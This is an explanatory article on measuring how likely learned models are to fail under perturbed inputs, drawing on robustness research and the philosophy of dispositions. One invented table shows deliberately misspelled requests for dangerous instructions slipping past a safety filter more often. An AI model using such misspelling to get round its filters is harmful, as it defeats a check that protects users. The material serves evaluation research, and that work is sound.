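# How to characterise a learned model's probability of failure under perturbed inputs

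## What it means for a model to fail under perturbed inputs

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from hand-written rules. Its probability of failure under perturbed inputs is the chance that it produces an unacceptable output when something has altered the input, such as static on a camera, a typing error in a question, or a sticker on a road sign. Engineers call this subject robustness. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, quote a draft international standard that defines robustness as the "degree" to which a system keeps performing as well as it should "under any circumstances". This definition makes robustness something to measure, but "any circumstances" is too broad to measure, so anyone who wants a number has to specify which circumstances count.

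Once training has ended, a model is a mathematical function. A network that reads handwritten digits takes 784 numbers, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image, and returns ten scores, one for each digit. Its answer is the digit with the highest score. The same image always gets the same answer, so the network's probability of failure depends on how likely it is to receive images it gets wrong. With a language model, chance also enters through the output, because the model returns probabilities for what comes next in a text and the software around it uses these to draw an answer piece by piece.

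### Three ways an input can change

Random corruption damages an input without regard to the model. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 kinds of damage, including noise, motion blur, fog and snow, to photographs from ImageNet, a standard object-recognition dataset, at five levels of severity each. ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as the older AlexNet on clean photographs (error rates of 23.9% and 43.5%), but it lost much of this advantage on the damaged ones, where its errors averaged 77% of AlexNet's.

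An adversarial change is one chosen because it makes the model fail. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest changes that would alter the label a network assigned. For one small digit classifier, changes with an average size of 0.058, on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1, caused errors on 100% of the training images, while random noise of size 0.1 caused none. The search continued until it succeeded, so the 100% rate was expected. The important results are how small the changes were and that larger random ones caused no errors.

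Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the label that a large image network gave to a photograph by moving every number in the input by 0.007, each in the direction that most increased the network's error. Random noise rarely does the same, because most of its effects cancel. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels and every weight has size 0.1. If all the pixel changes push the score the same way, it moves by 0.007 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 7. If each change has a random sign, the score typically moves by 0.07, a hundred times less. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, dispute that this linear arithmetic explains why networks have adversarial examples, because the score itself also grows with the number of pixels. They agree that random noise rarely changes the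 label, since a random step in a space of many dimensions is seldom in the direction of the nearest point where the label changes.

Inputs can also change because natural conditions change, without an opponent or a damaged file. For example, a model that learned to read road signs only from summer photographs might be used in December behind a scratched lens. Wang and colleagues call the gap between training and operating environments dataset shift; it is also commonly called distribution shift. Unlike the other two kinds of change, it leaves no original input for comparison, so a photograph taken in December can't be compared with a summer version the way a foggy copy can be compared with the clean photograph.

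### The failure event, the perturbation class and the weighting

Three choices make this idea precise enough to measure. One is the failure event, the exact condition on the output that counts as failing. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) defines it with a property function s(x), which is zero or more when the model fails on x and negative when it does not. For a digit reader, s is the highest score among the wrong digits minus the score of the correct digit. If an image of a 3 gets 6.1 for "3" and 4.9 for "8", its nearest rival, then s = −1.2 and the network has not failed. If noise changes those scores to 5.0 and 5.3, then s = +0.3 and it has failed. Property functions can also describe other kinds of failure. The paper uses a separate s for each of ten safety properties of a network that picks one of five steering decisions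 to keep an unmanned aircraft clear of another.

Whether a network fails on a perturbed image depends on which answer counts as correct. Webb and colleagues compare its answer with the one it gave on the original image, while *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) compares it with the true label. If a network reads a 3 as an 8 both in the original image and under every perturbation, it never fails by the first standard but always fails by the second.

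Language models raise further questions of this kind, such as whether a refusal is a failure. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test made of easy questions, counts refusals as failures. Its strictest measure credits a family of four related prompts only if the model answers correctly in all sixteen runs. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0% on this measure and would have scored 67.4% if refusals had counted as correct.

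The perturbation class is the set of all changes that a claim covers. For images, it is often a "ball" around the original, which contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some limit ε. It can also be all rotations of up to five degrees. For text, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) uses seven families of change, including paraphrase, input noise, formatting and irrelevant context, and finds that the severity at which a model breaks down depends on the family. GPT-4o mini failed on context-related changes that Gemini 2.5 Flash handled. A reader therefore needs to know the perturbation class to interpret a claim that a model is "robust".

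The weighting is a probability distribution over inputs and perturbations. A uniform weighting treats every image in the ball alike. Hendrycks and Dietterich define theirs as an approximation to how often each corruption occurs in the real world. Buyers and regulators usually want that real-world frequency, but it is much harder to find out. Webb and colleagues mention that a weighting could also reflect how damaging different failures are, though the result is then closer to an expected harm than to a frequency.

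### The failure probability as an integral

Let p(x) be the weighting, written as a density over the altered inputs, and let 1{s(x) ≥ 0} equal 1 wherever the model fails and 0 elsewhere. Webb and colleagues define the failure probability as

P(failure) = ∫ 1{s(x) ≥ 0} p(x) dx.

The integral adds up the weight of every input on which the model fails. If p covers only the perturbations of one starting image, the result is that image's per-input failure probability.

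Suppose the only perturbation is a shift in brightness, δ, between −0.1 and 0.1, and the network misclassifies a particular image of a 3 whenever δ exceeds 0.098. If δ is uniformly distributed, the failure probability is 1%, because the failing interval has length 0.002 out of a total of 0.2. If small shifts are more common than large ones, and the density falls linearly from a peak at δ = 0 to zero at ±0.1, the failure probability is 0.02%. This is fifty times lower, although the network fails on the same inputs.

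Some later work reports one minus the value of this integral, which Zhang and colleagues call "probabilistic robustness". *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) uses almost the same name for a binary property, which an input has if the share of its perturbations that cause failure is no larger than a stated tolerance.

An older approach, formal verification, tries to prove that no input in the class makes the model fail. If the proof succeeds, the indicator is 0 throughout the class and the integral is exactly zero, whatever the weighting. The integral can also be zero when some inputs fail, because a set of inputs can have probability zero without being empty. Tanay and Griffin give the example of a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative, and gets every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random from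 a continuous range is irrational with probability one, so the failure probability is zero. But every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, and the classifier is wrong on all of them.

Real networks rarely have failures whose total probability is zero. Their scores usually vary continuously with the input, so a point where s is above zero is surrounded by other failing points. Any weighting with some density everywhere in the class gives that neighbourhood a positive probability. Only failures at exact ties, where s = 0, can have zero probability. In practice, a bigger concern is a neighbourhood whose probability is positive but extremely small. Random tests would almost never land in it, so a long run of tests without a failure does not show that the integral is zero.

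### Three sources of randomness

A digit reader's failure probability depends on two random draws, the image and the perturbation applied to it. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, therefore averages first over the perturbations of each input and then over inputs. A language model usually adds a third draw, because the software picks each piece of the answer at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely pieces. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that one small model, Gemma-3N-E4B-it, run repeatedly on the same prompts at both settings, had a failure probability of about 6.8% at temperature 0.7 and 7.6% at temperature 1.0.

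"The failure probability" is undefined until each of the three draws has a stated distribution. Suppose a model receives only two questions, A and B, each either clean or with typing errors, and every answer is either right or wrong. The table gives the model's chance of a wrong answer when it samples its answer and when it always gives the more likely one.

| Question and wording | Sampled answer | Likelier answer |
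|---|---|---|
| A, clean | 2% | 0% |
| A, typing errors | 10% | 0% |
| B, clean | 10% | 0% |
| B, typing errors | 60% | 100% |

Suppose 90% of users ask question A and 10% ask question B, 20% of the inputs for each question contain typing errors, and the model samples. Question A then fails 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6% of the time and question B fails 20% of the time, so the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 3.6% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.2%. The rate becomes 11.8% if half the users ask B, 8.9% if instead half the inputs for each question contain typing errors, and 2% if instead the model does not sample. Somebody free to choose the mix of questions, the frequency of typing errors and whether the model samples could report anything from 0% (only clean A, no sampling) to 100% (only B with typing errors, no sampling) for the same model.

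Kelly and colleagues measured these levels separately in their test of current models. They ran 18 models six times on each of 544 prompts, grouped into 136 families of four. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, failed on 2.2% of single runs but on 7.6% of families under the sixteen-out-of-sixteen rule, so the choice of failure event more than triples the number. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from prompts that failed all six times and half from prompts with mixed results. Six runs are few for separating these two groups, because a prompt that fails 90% of the time still has about a 53% chance of failing all six. Kelly and colleagues also kept only prompts that had already caused at least one failure in a panel of earlier models. This selection favours prompts that are likely to cause failures, so 2.2% is not the rate that an ordinary user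 would see.

### From whether to how often

Early researchers asked whether a failing input exists. Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that one could be found near almost any image. They guessed that such inputs were extremely rare, but left how often they occur to future research. For some years afterwards, researchers mostly worked on finding failing inputs faster, defending against them, or proving that none existed.

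In 2018, Webb and colleagues criticised the yes-or-no question of whether any perturbed input makes a network fail. A yes is the same answer whether one image in a billion fails or one in three, so it doesn't measure how robust the network is. Proving that the answer is no can take an infeasible amount of computation for a network of useful size. Their example was a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car, which will almost certainly be imperfect, though the manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe to deploy. They argued that most applications have some acceptable level of risk, so it is enough to show that the failure probability is below that level.

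Engineers who test aircraft and vehicles were making similar distinctions. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure, and links the last to acceptance and certification. Whether any failure exists still matters in security, because an attacker needs only one input that works and will search for it.

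Measuring how often models fail is still the smaller field. Zhao listed 15 papers on measuring probabilistic robustness published between 2019 and early 2025, nearly all about image classifiers, and found that they shared no benchmark. *PRBench* (2025) introduced one that November.

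## Describing failure as a disposition of a particular system

A failure probability describes what a model would do, including on inputs it will never receive. Philosophers call such a property a disposition. Their usual example is fragility. A wine glass in a cupboard is fragile even if nothing ever hits it. Similarly, a classifier that has never processed a foggy photograph may be prone to misread one. Measuring a disposition requires saying what it consists in and which object has it. Philosophers have found even fragility hard to define, and several of the same difficulties arise when engineers test learned models.

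### Finks, masks and Achilles' heels

On the simplest definition, a thing is fragile if it would break when struck. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) gives the general form, known as the simple conditional analysis. An object is disposed at a given time to respond in a certain way to a stimulus if and only if it would respond that way were it to undergo the stimulus at that time. For a learned model, the stimulus is a perturbed input and the response is the failure event. The definition suggests an easy test, which is to apply the stimulus and see what happens.

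The philosopher C. B. Martin refuted this definition with an imaginary device, the electro-fink, which is connected to a live wire and cuts the current as soon as a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live, so it is disposed to conduct when touched, but it would not conduct if anything touched it. Lewis points out that a fast circuit-breaker does much the same. Philosophers call such a disposition "finkish", because it vanishes when someone tests it. A learned model could also have a finkish disposition to fail. Suppose a program monitors a camera and, whenever it detects noise, loads noise-resistant weights (the numbers a network learns in training) before the network processes the image. The network would misread noisy images with its present weights, but a tester who sent it noisy images would never see it fail.

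Lewis's remedy is to hold the disposition's causal basis fixed. A glass is fragile if it has some intrinsic property, such as its molecular structure, that together with a blow would cause the glass to break, provided the glass kept that property long enough. In a network, the weights are the causal basis, so the tester should freeze them during the test.

This remedy does not help with masks. The standard example is a fragile glass inside packing material. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains that the glass keeps its structure when someone strikes the parcel, but the packing stops the blow from breaking it. The glass still seems fragile, although it does not meet Lewis's condition. One reply is to narrow the stimulus, so that fragility means breaking when struck without packing. The philosophers Choi and Gundersen accept the consequence that a wrapped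 glass is not disposed to break when struck, only when struck unwrapped.

Narrowing the stimulus leads to another problem, which Manley and Wasserman (2008) call Achilles' heels in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*. They imagine a concrete block that withstands heavy blows but would break if it landed on one particular corner at a certain angle and with a certain force. If fragility is defined by exactly that drop, the block counts as fragile, and a crystal glass that survives only that drop counts as sturdy. Image classifiers often resemble the block. The digit classifier that Szegedy and colleagues studied made errors after tiny changes chosen to cause them but none after larger random changes, so its response to any single change would be a poor guide to how prone to failure it is.

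### A suitable proportion of cases

Manley and Wasserman's solution is to count cases. An object is disposed to give a response under some condition if it would give that response in a suitable proportion of the specific cases of that condition. Each case of dropping, for example, has its own height, angle, surface and so on. The concrete block breaks in very few of these cases and the crystal glass in nearly all. The proposal also explains how one thing can be more fragile than another, which a single conditional cannot do because it is either true or false. What counts as "suitable" depends on the context. In one of their examples, a man is disposed to become violent in the evening, though he does so on only about a third of evenings.

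This is very close to a failure probability. If the condition is that the input has undergone a perturbation in the class, and the response is failure, then the proportion of cases in which the model fails is Webb and colleagues' integral with a uniform weighting. The "suitable" proportion works like the tolerance in Robey and colleagues' definition of a robust input. Manley and Wasserman need such a threshold because they are explaining the word "fragile", which either applies or doesn't, but an engineer can report the proportion itself.

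Describing failure as a proportion of cases requires a way to measure that proportion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there are infinitely many cases, and that most of the infinite sets involved are the same size. For example, there are as many brightness shifts between 0.098 and 0.1 as between −0.1 and 0.1, because one can pair them off. Counting therefore gives no proportion, so one has to measure length instead, and length depends on the scale. Suppose a blur spreads each point of an image into a disc with a radius of up to 10 pixels, and a classifier fails when the radius exceeds 5. It fails for 50% of the range of radii but 75% of the range of disc areas, because area grows with the square of the radius. Each weighting is uniform on its own scale, and nothing about the classifier determines which to use.

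Vetter's *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* raises a different problem, about how specific each case has to be. An object might have a 99% chance of breaking in every kind of drop. On the usual reading, it "would" break in a given kind of drop only if it breaks in all of the closest possible situations of that kind. Because of the 1% chance that it survives, this condition fails for every kind of drop. The proportion of cases in which the object would break is therefore zero, so it does not count as fragile even though it breaks 99 times in 100.

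Vetter concludes that the cases must be maximally specific. Each one is an entire possible world, including everything that happens before and after the drop, with the object and the time marked. This leaves nothing to chance within a case. The object either breaks or doesn't, and it breaks in about 99% of cases. Manley and Wasserman had suggested replacing "would break" with "would probably break". Vetter replies that this needs two thresholds, one for how probable the breaking must be and one for how many such cases there must be, when one is enough.

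Language models that sample their answers are like Vetter's object. If a case consists only of a prompt, a model that fails 99% of the time on every prompt has no prompt on which it "would" fail. Vetter's solution amounts to including the random numbers that the software draws in the case, so that each pair of prompt and draw has a definite result.

This solution is simpler, but it removes a useful distinction. Suppose one model fails 10% of the time on every prompt, and another always fails on one prompt in ten and never on the rest. Both fail in 10% of the pairs. If we instead count the prompts on which each model "would probably fail", the share is zero for the first model and 10% for the second. The difference matters to users because asking again often helps with occasional failures but never with permanent ones. Per-input failure probabilities keep this information, and their average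 is still 10% for both models.

"Proportion" is also harder to define when the cases are maximally specific. Blur can be measured by radius or area, but entire possible worlds have no obvious common scale. A proportion of them can only be a probability under some weighting, and the object itself does not determine the weighting.

Vetter also complains that the word "suitable" covers too much. A typical fragile glass might break in 70% of the cases in which someone drops it, but in less than 1% of all the situations it could be in, because in most of them it is safe in a cupboard. Learned models have the same two kinds of failure rate. If 1% of all photographs are heavily fogged and a classifier fails on 70% of those and on no others, its failure rate is 70% on heavily fogged photographs but 0.7% overall.

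### Definitions for machine learning

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define robustness as a relation between two things. The target is what should stay stable, such as a model's accuracy in use. The modifier is what changes, such as the kind of data it receives. A domain states which changes count, and a tolerance states how much the target may move. In symbols, target T is robust to modifier M if, for every value m in the domain,

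d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α,

where d measures the difference between two values of the target, α is the tolerance, and "do" means that somebody sets the modifier to m or could set it. As with fragility, nobody has to make the change for the claim to be true.

Their main example is a model that diagnoses COVID-19 from X-ray images. Suppose its error rate is 4% on the scanner used in training, 5% and 6% on two other scanners, and 11% on a fourth. With a tolerance of three percentage points, the error rate is robust if the domain contains only the first three scanners, but not if it contains all four. The error rate must stay within the tolerance on every scanner in the domain, so one bad scanner makes it fragile, just as one bad corner would make the concrete block fragile. But the target here, the error rate, is an average over many patients, so a few misread images need not matter. The definition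 therefore allows both worst-case and average-case claims, depending on the chosen target.

Robustness measures how much a model's performance changes across conditions, so a model that is wrong 60% of the time on every scanner has a perfectly robust error rate. Freiesleben and Grote say that robustness presupposes good performance under the model's training conditions, so a report of robustness should include the error rate on unperturbed inputs.

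Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from success instead of failure. Roughly, a model is able to do something if there are background conditions, such as a way of wording the prompt, under which it reliably succeeds when it "tries". They count an output as an attempt at a task if aiming at that task best explains the output, and they don't assume that models have intentions. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model's answer is correct, but it isn't evidence that the model can add.

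Their behavioural test for an attempt perturbs the input. The output should change when the task changes, for instance when 23 becomes 24, and stay the same when only the wording changes. An evaluator discards the outputs that are not attempts and calculates the success rate on the rest, which can change the failure rate considerably. If a model gets 1,000 questions, makes no attempt at 100 of them and gets 45 of the others wrong, it fails on 14.5% of the questions but on only 5% of its attempts.

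This test can discard the failures that a robustness study looks for. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked "What is 23 + 34?" and 56 when asked for "the sum of 23 and 34". Its output has changed with the wording, so a strict evaluator would discard it as not an attempt. Harding and Sharadin offer the test as one option among several, and they ask whether a model has an ability under the most favourable conditions. How often it fails under given conditions is a separate question, and answering it requires counting the outputs that their procedure discards.

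### A curve instead of a score

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue that the right description of a disposition is a curve. They write it as

p(v | π, θ),

the probability of a behaviour v given the context π and the properties θ of the system. To measure fragility, one holds the glass fixed, varies the force of the blow and records how often glasses of that kind break. To measure a model's tendency to fail, one holds the model fixed and varies the features of the input that are thought to cause failure.

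They argue that a benchmark average does not measure a disposition. They compare a model's score of, say, 62.5% on a set of competition mathematics problems to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea with eight improvised indicators, including tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and people's hands. If five of the eight react, the tea has a "temperature" of 62.5%. Hotter tea scores higher, but the number depends on which indicators were available and does not extend to temperatures outside their range.

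In red-teaming, testers try to provoke bad behaviour in a few contexts where they think failure is likely. The results therefore can't show whether a model fails readily or only under contrived pressure.

The following invented example shows what an average leaves out. Two models answer questions that contain different numbers of typing errors.

| Typing errors | Model A fails | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|
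| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% |
| 4 | 10% | 8% |
| 6 | 10% | 28% |

On a benchmark with equal numbers of each kind of question, both models fail 10% of the time, and a red team could find failures in both. But if 70% of real questions contain no errors, 20% contain two and 10% contain four, model A still fails 10% of the time and model B only 2.1%. A reader can calculate these rates for any group of users from the curves, but not from the averages alone.

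So the failure probability combines the curve with a weighting. Voudouris and colleagues are right that the average alone does not describe the model's disposition. The average may still be all a buyer needs if the benchmark's mix of questions matches the buyer's own.

### Four steps for measuring the curve

The first step in the procedure is to define the subject, meaning the exact system under test. It might be a model on its own, a model with particular instructions and sampling settings, or a whole product with filters and search tools.

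Next, the researcher proposes which features of the context affect the behaviour. Voudouris and colleagues call this step hypothesising the causal basis, by which they mean features of the situation as well as the internal properties Lewis had in mind. For arithmetic, the features might be the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. For a model's willingness to give forbidden advice, they might be how the user justifies the request, how urgent it seems and whether anyone appears to be monitoring. The researcher has to show that these features affect the behaviour, but doesn't have to explain how they act inside the model. Voudouris and colleagues admit that nobody has a mature theory of which features matter, but argue that early thermometer makers made progress with wrong theories of heat because they stated their assumptions and could correct them.

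The third step is to put each feature on a scale before testing the model. If "difficult" only means "the model got it wrong", saying that the model fails on difficult questions explains nothing. They make a similar complaint about how AI evaluators usually apply item response theory, a statistical method from exam research. The method estimates question difficulty and system ability together from a table of right and wrong answers, so adding a stronger system to the table can change the measured ability of all the others, even though they have not changed.

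Finally, the researcher varies the features, runs the model repeatedly at each setting and fits a curve to the results. The curve may also allow predictions about conditions too dangerous to test. Engineers estimate a material's strength without pulling it apart, and Voudouris and colleagues similarly suggest testing harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones and extrapolating from the results. They say the main scientific difficulty is finding features that harmless and dangerous tasks share.

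The procedure only partly avoids the problem of weighting. A digit reader always gives the same answer to the same image, so if π describes the image completely, the probability of failure is either 0 or 1. The curve against noise level is smooth only because many noise patterns have the same level, and some cause failure while others don't. Each point on the curve is therefore an average over everything that π leaves out. In the table above, model B's 8% at four typing errors might be 2% when the errors fall in unimportant words and 30% when they fall in names and numbers. A researcher who spread the errors differently would get a different curve for the same model.

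### A model with and without a safety filter

The choice of which system to test can change a result more than the choice of perturbation. Suppose a language model receives requests for dangerous instructions, and failure means that such instructions reach the user. A separate filter program reads each answer and blocks those it recognises as dangerous. The requests are either plainly worded or deliberately misspelled, and the misspellings carry over into the answers.

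| Requests | Bare model fails | Dangerous answers blocked | Filtered system fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4% | 95% | 0.2% |
| Misspelled | 3% | 40% | 1.8% |

The filtered system fails when the model produces a dangerous answer and the filter misses it, so its failure rate for plain requests is 4% × 5% = 0.2%. Misspelling makes the filtered system nine times more likely to fail. A tester who looked only at the bare model would conclude that misspelling is harmless, because it makes that model slightly less likely to fail.

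The filter also affects ordinary questions. Suppose failure now means that the user doesn't get a correct answer. If the bare model fails on 5% of these questions and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of correct answers, the filtered system fails on 5% + 0.95% = 5.95%. The filtered system is safer than the bare model but slightly less useful, and a single failure rate for each system would not capture both differences.

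Researchers differ on how to describe a model deployed with a filter. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its central mathematical function and treat filters as background conditions. They say that under a perfect filter the model would keep its general ability to produce the harmful output and lose only the ability to do so in that deployment. The filter would mask the general ability, as packing masks the fragility of a glass. For Voudouris and colleagues, adding a filter changes which system is being measured, and a tester should not confuse the fragility of a glass with that of the glass and its box. Both descriptions imply the same behaviour for each system, and Harding and Sharadin regard the boundary of the model as largely a matter of convention.

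It does matter which part of a system accounts for its low failure rate. Lewis describes Willie, a weak and peaceful man who is dangerous to mess with because his very large brother is neither weak nor peaceful. The disposition that protects Willie belongs to his brother. Similarly, most of the safety of the filtered system in the table comes from the filter, so anyone who runs the model without it gets the bare model's failure rates.

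### Tendencies that can be too strong or too weak

A model sometimes fails because it has too much or too little of a tendency, rather than because the task is too hard. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call these tendencies propensities and give a formula for their effect. In one of their examples, a model chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average winnings are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A model that is too cautious takes the $10, and one that is too reckless tries for the $500.

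In the usual model of ability, the chance of success rises steadily with ability, along an S-shaped curve σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Here θ is the model's level of the propensity, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the task's "ideal band". A and the steepness a are chosen so that success is certain in the middle of the band and about 50% likely at its edges. If u is infinite, the formula becomes the usual one for ability.

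In the money example, the band for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1. With the standard settings, the formula gives a 100% chance of success at θ = −1, 54% at θ = 1 and 17% at θ = 2. An instruction that made a model more cautious, moving it from θ = −1 to θ = 2, would therefore raise its chance of failure from 0% to 83%, even though the task would be no harder.

To test this, they wrote about 250 easy multiple-choice questions for each of four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. GPT-4.1 estimated the ideal band for each question from a written scale. They then gave twelve language models instructions that pushed them towards one end of each scale or the other, in seven degrees. In most cases, the measured propensity correlated with the instructions at 0.9 or more. Exceptions included GPT-4o on introversion, at 0.60.

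They also tested whether propensities help predict failures on other tasks. They trained a classifier to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using ratings of the abilities the question required, then added ratings of the propensities. They measured the classifier's accuracy as the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On 360 questions, half of which could not be answered from the text supplied, adding the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge raised this chance from about 0.68 by an average of 0.016 to 0.019.

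A harder test used six existing benchmarks, including law-school and civil-service entrance questions. When the classifier predicted results on a benchmark it had not been trained on, adding propensities raised its accuracy by 0.019, and accuracy improved for 10 of 12 models (p = 0.0068). When its training data included questions from all six benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.38).

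These results suggest that propensities carry a little information that transfers to new tasks. They support the formula only indirectly, because the classifier used the ratings of the questions and did not calculate any system's chance of success with the formula. Another way of describing the same tendencies might have worked as well.

### Whether a probability can itself be a disposition

Voudouris and colleagues use probabilities to describe a disposition. The philosopher Karl Popper made the stronger claim that a probability is a disposition, the tendency of an experimental set-up to produce a certain outcome. Philosophers also call this tendency a propensity, but they don't mean a personality-like trait such as caution. In *21 Arguments Against Propensity Analyses of Probability*, Eagle (2003) concedes that some of the arguments are better than others, but holds that their number and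 variety make any such analysis unlikely to succeed.

One objection is that the analysis is circular. Popper explained propensities as dispositions of a certain kind, as generalised forces and as weighted possibilities. According to *Karl Popper's propensity interpretation of probability*, each of these explanations already relies on the concept of probability. If a model's 5% propensity to fail just means that it has a 5% probability of failing, calling that probability a propensity does not explain it.

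Another objection, known as Humphreys' paradox, concerns the probability of an earlier event given a later one. In the earlier example of a model that answers questions with typing errors, the model failed on question A 10% of the time with errors and 2% without, and 20% of the inputs for that question contained errors. So 56% of the failures on question A came from inputs with errors (2% out of 3.6%). This probability is valid and useful for deciding what to fix, but it is hard to see as a tendency, because a wrong answer has no tendency to put typing errors into a question that someone has already written. *Propensities and pragmatism* responds by giving up the claim that propensities are probabilities and returning to the philosopher Charles Peirce's older idea of probabilistic dispositions.

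These objections apply to anyone who treats a failure probability as a physical property of the model alone, or who says that a digit reader has a 1% tendency to misread a particular image. That 1% comes entirely from the weighting over perturbations. The objections do not apply to a failure probability calculated from stated distributions, because the calculation needs no theory of what probability is. They also do not apply to a language model's sampled answers, because the software itself contains the probabilities it samples from.

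## Choosing the perturbations and how much weight each gets

A useful perturbation class contains the changes that a model's inputs will undergo in use, and none that alter the correct answer. Researchers mostly work with norm balls, parametrised changes such as rotation, catalogues of corruptions, and rewordings of text. Each of these omits some changes that occur in use, and each can include some that alter the correct answer. The tester must also choose how to weight the perturbations, and even uniform weights involve assumptions.

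### Norm balls

A norm measures the size of a change. The ball with limit ε introduced earlier uses the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Researchers also count the changed pixels and call this the L0 norm.

These balls leave out changes that look small but alter pixel values a lot. Moving a checkerboard of one-pixel squares sideways by one pixel swaps black and white at every pixel, which is the largest possible change in the L∞ norm. *PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) gives the practical example of a self-driving car whose camera shakes on a bumpy road and takes rotated or blurred photographs.

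Norm balls can also contain changes that alter the correct answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They then altered digits by up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted an alteration as successful when more than 70% of the people who saw the result agreed on a new digit. An automatic method succeeded 37% of the time, and changes made by hand succeeded 88%.

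For 87% of test images, one network provably kept the correct label under every change in this ball, which allows up to 0.4 per pixel. Yet its labels matched people's on only 60% of the automatically altered digits and 12% of the hand-altered ones. The proof is valid, but it includes cases where the network still labels an image "3" after it has become a 5. The problem is easiest to see at ε = 0.5, where the balls around all ten digits contain the same plain grey image because every pixel value is within 0.5 of mid-grey.

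A better measure of distance would not remove the need to check labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance that always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because it could be used to label any image by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

An easy partial check is to measure the distance between differently labelled images. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) relies on an earlier finding that in real image datasets this distance is at least 2r, where r is usually three to seven times the ε used in robustness studies. This supports the use of small balls, but the check compares only images already in the dataset, and the altered digits were new. Altered images like these barely affect an average over random noise,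 because random noise almost never turns a 3 into a 5, but they can make a worst-case result meaningless.

### Parametrised changes

A parametrised change applies a function with a few adjustable settings, such as the angle of a rotation, the size of a colour shift or the width of a blur. The class consists of every result the function can produce within a stated range of settings. With only one or two settings, a tester can cover the whole range.

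A perturbation class leaves out any input that its function cannot produce. If a tester treats rotation and blur as two separate classes, neither contains a photograph that is both rotated and blurred, though a bumpy road would often produce one.

Zhang and colleagues assume that no setting in the range changes the correct label, so the tester has to choose a range for which this is true. Most objects keep their label when rotated by 5 degrees, but a 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9. Looking at images from both ends of the range catches many mistakes, though the effect of a setting can depend on the image. For example, the same increase in brightness makes objects easier to see in a dark photograph and harder to see in a bright one (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*).

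### Catalogues of corruptions

A catalogue such as Hendrycks and Dietterich's lets researchers compare many models on the same images, but its five severity levels may cover little of the range that matters. Shen and colleagues measured damage on a scale from 0, for an intact image, to 1, for an image with no visual information. Across the nine corruptions they checked, the catalogue covered between 33% of this scale (motion blur and glass blur) and 59% (brightness). For one common kind of noise, it had almost no images below 0.5. When they averaged accuracy over the whole scale rather than over the catalogue's images, two versions of ResNet-50 swapped places in the ranking for that noise.

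A corrupted photograph keeps the label of the original, even if the damage makes the object unrecognisable. Shen and colleagues showed images to 7,718 people for a fifth of a second each and asked them to choose among 16 categories. People's accuracy fell slowly as damage increased, then steeply after a turning point. A network's errors beyond that point are weaker evidence of a defect. But networks can exceed human accuracy, as the three best did when damage from noise exceeded 0.85.

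Catalogues also omit whatever their makers did not think of, and human judgement is a poor guide to what they can safely leave out. People coped equally well with normally distributed and uniformly distributed noise, but most networks did better relative to people on the uniform noise.

### Rewordings of text

No formula defines the set of rewordings that keep a question's meaning, so testers generate candidates and filter them. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite benchmark questions and discarded rewrites that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining rewrite asked for exactly the same information, and another model checked that the original and the rewrite each implied the other. Human reviewers checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the procedure 92–98% of the time,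 depending on the dataset.

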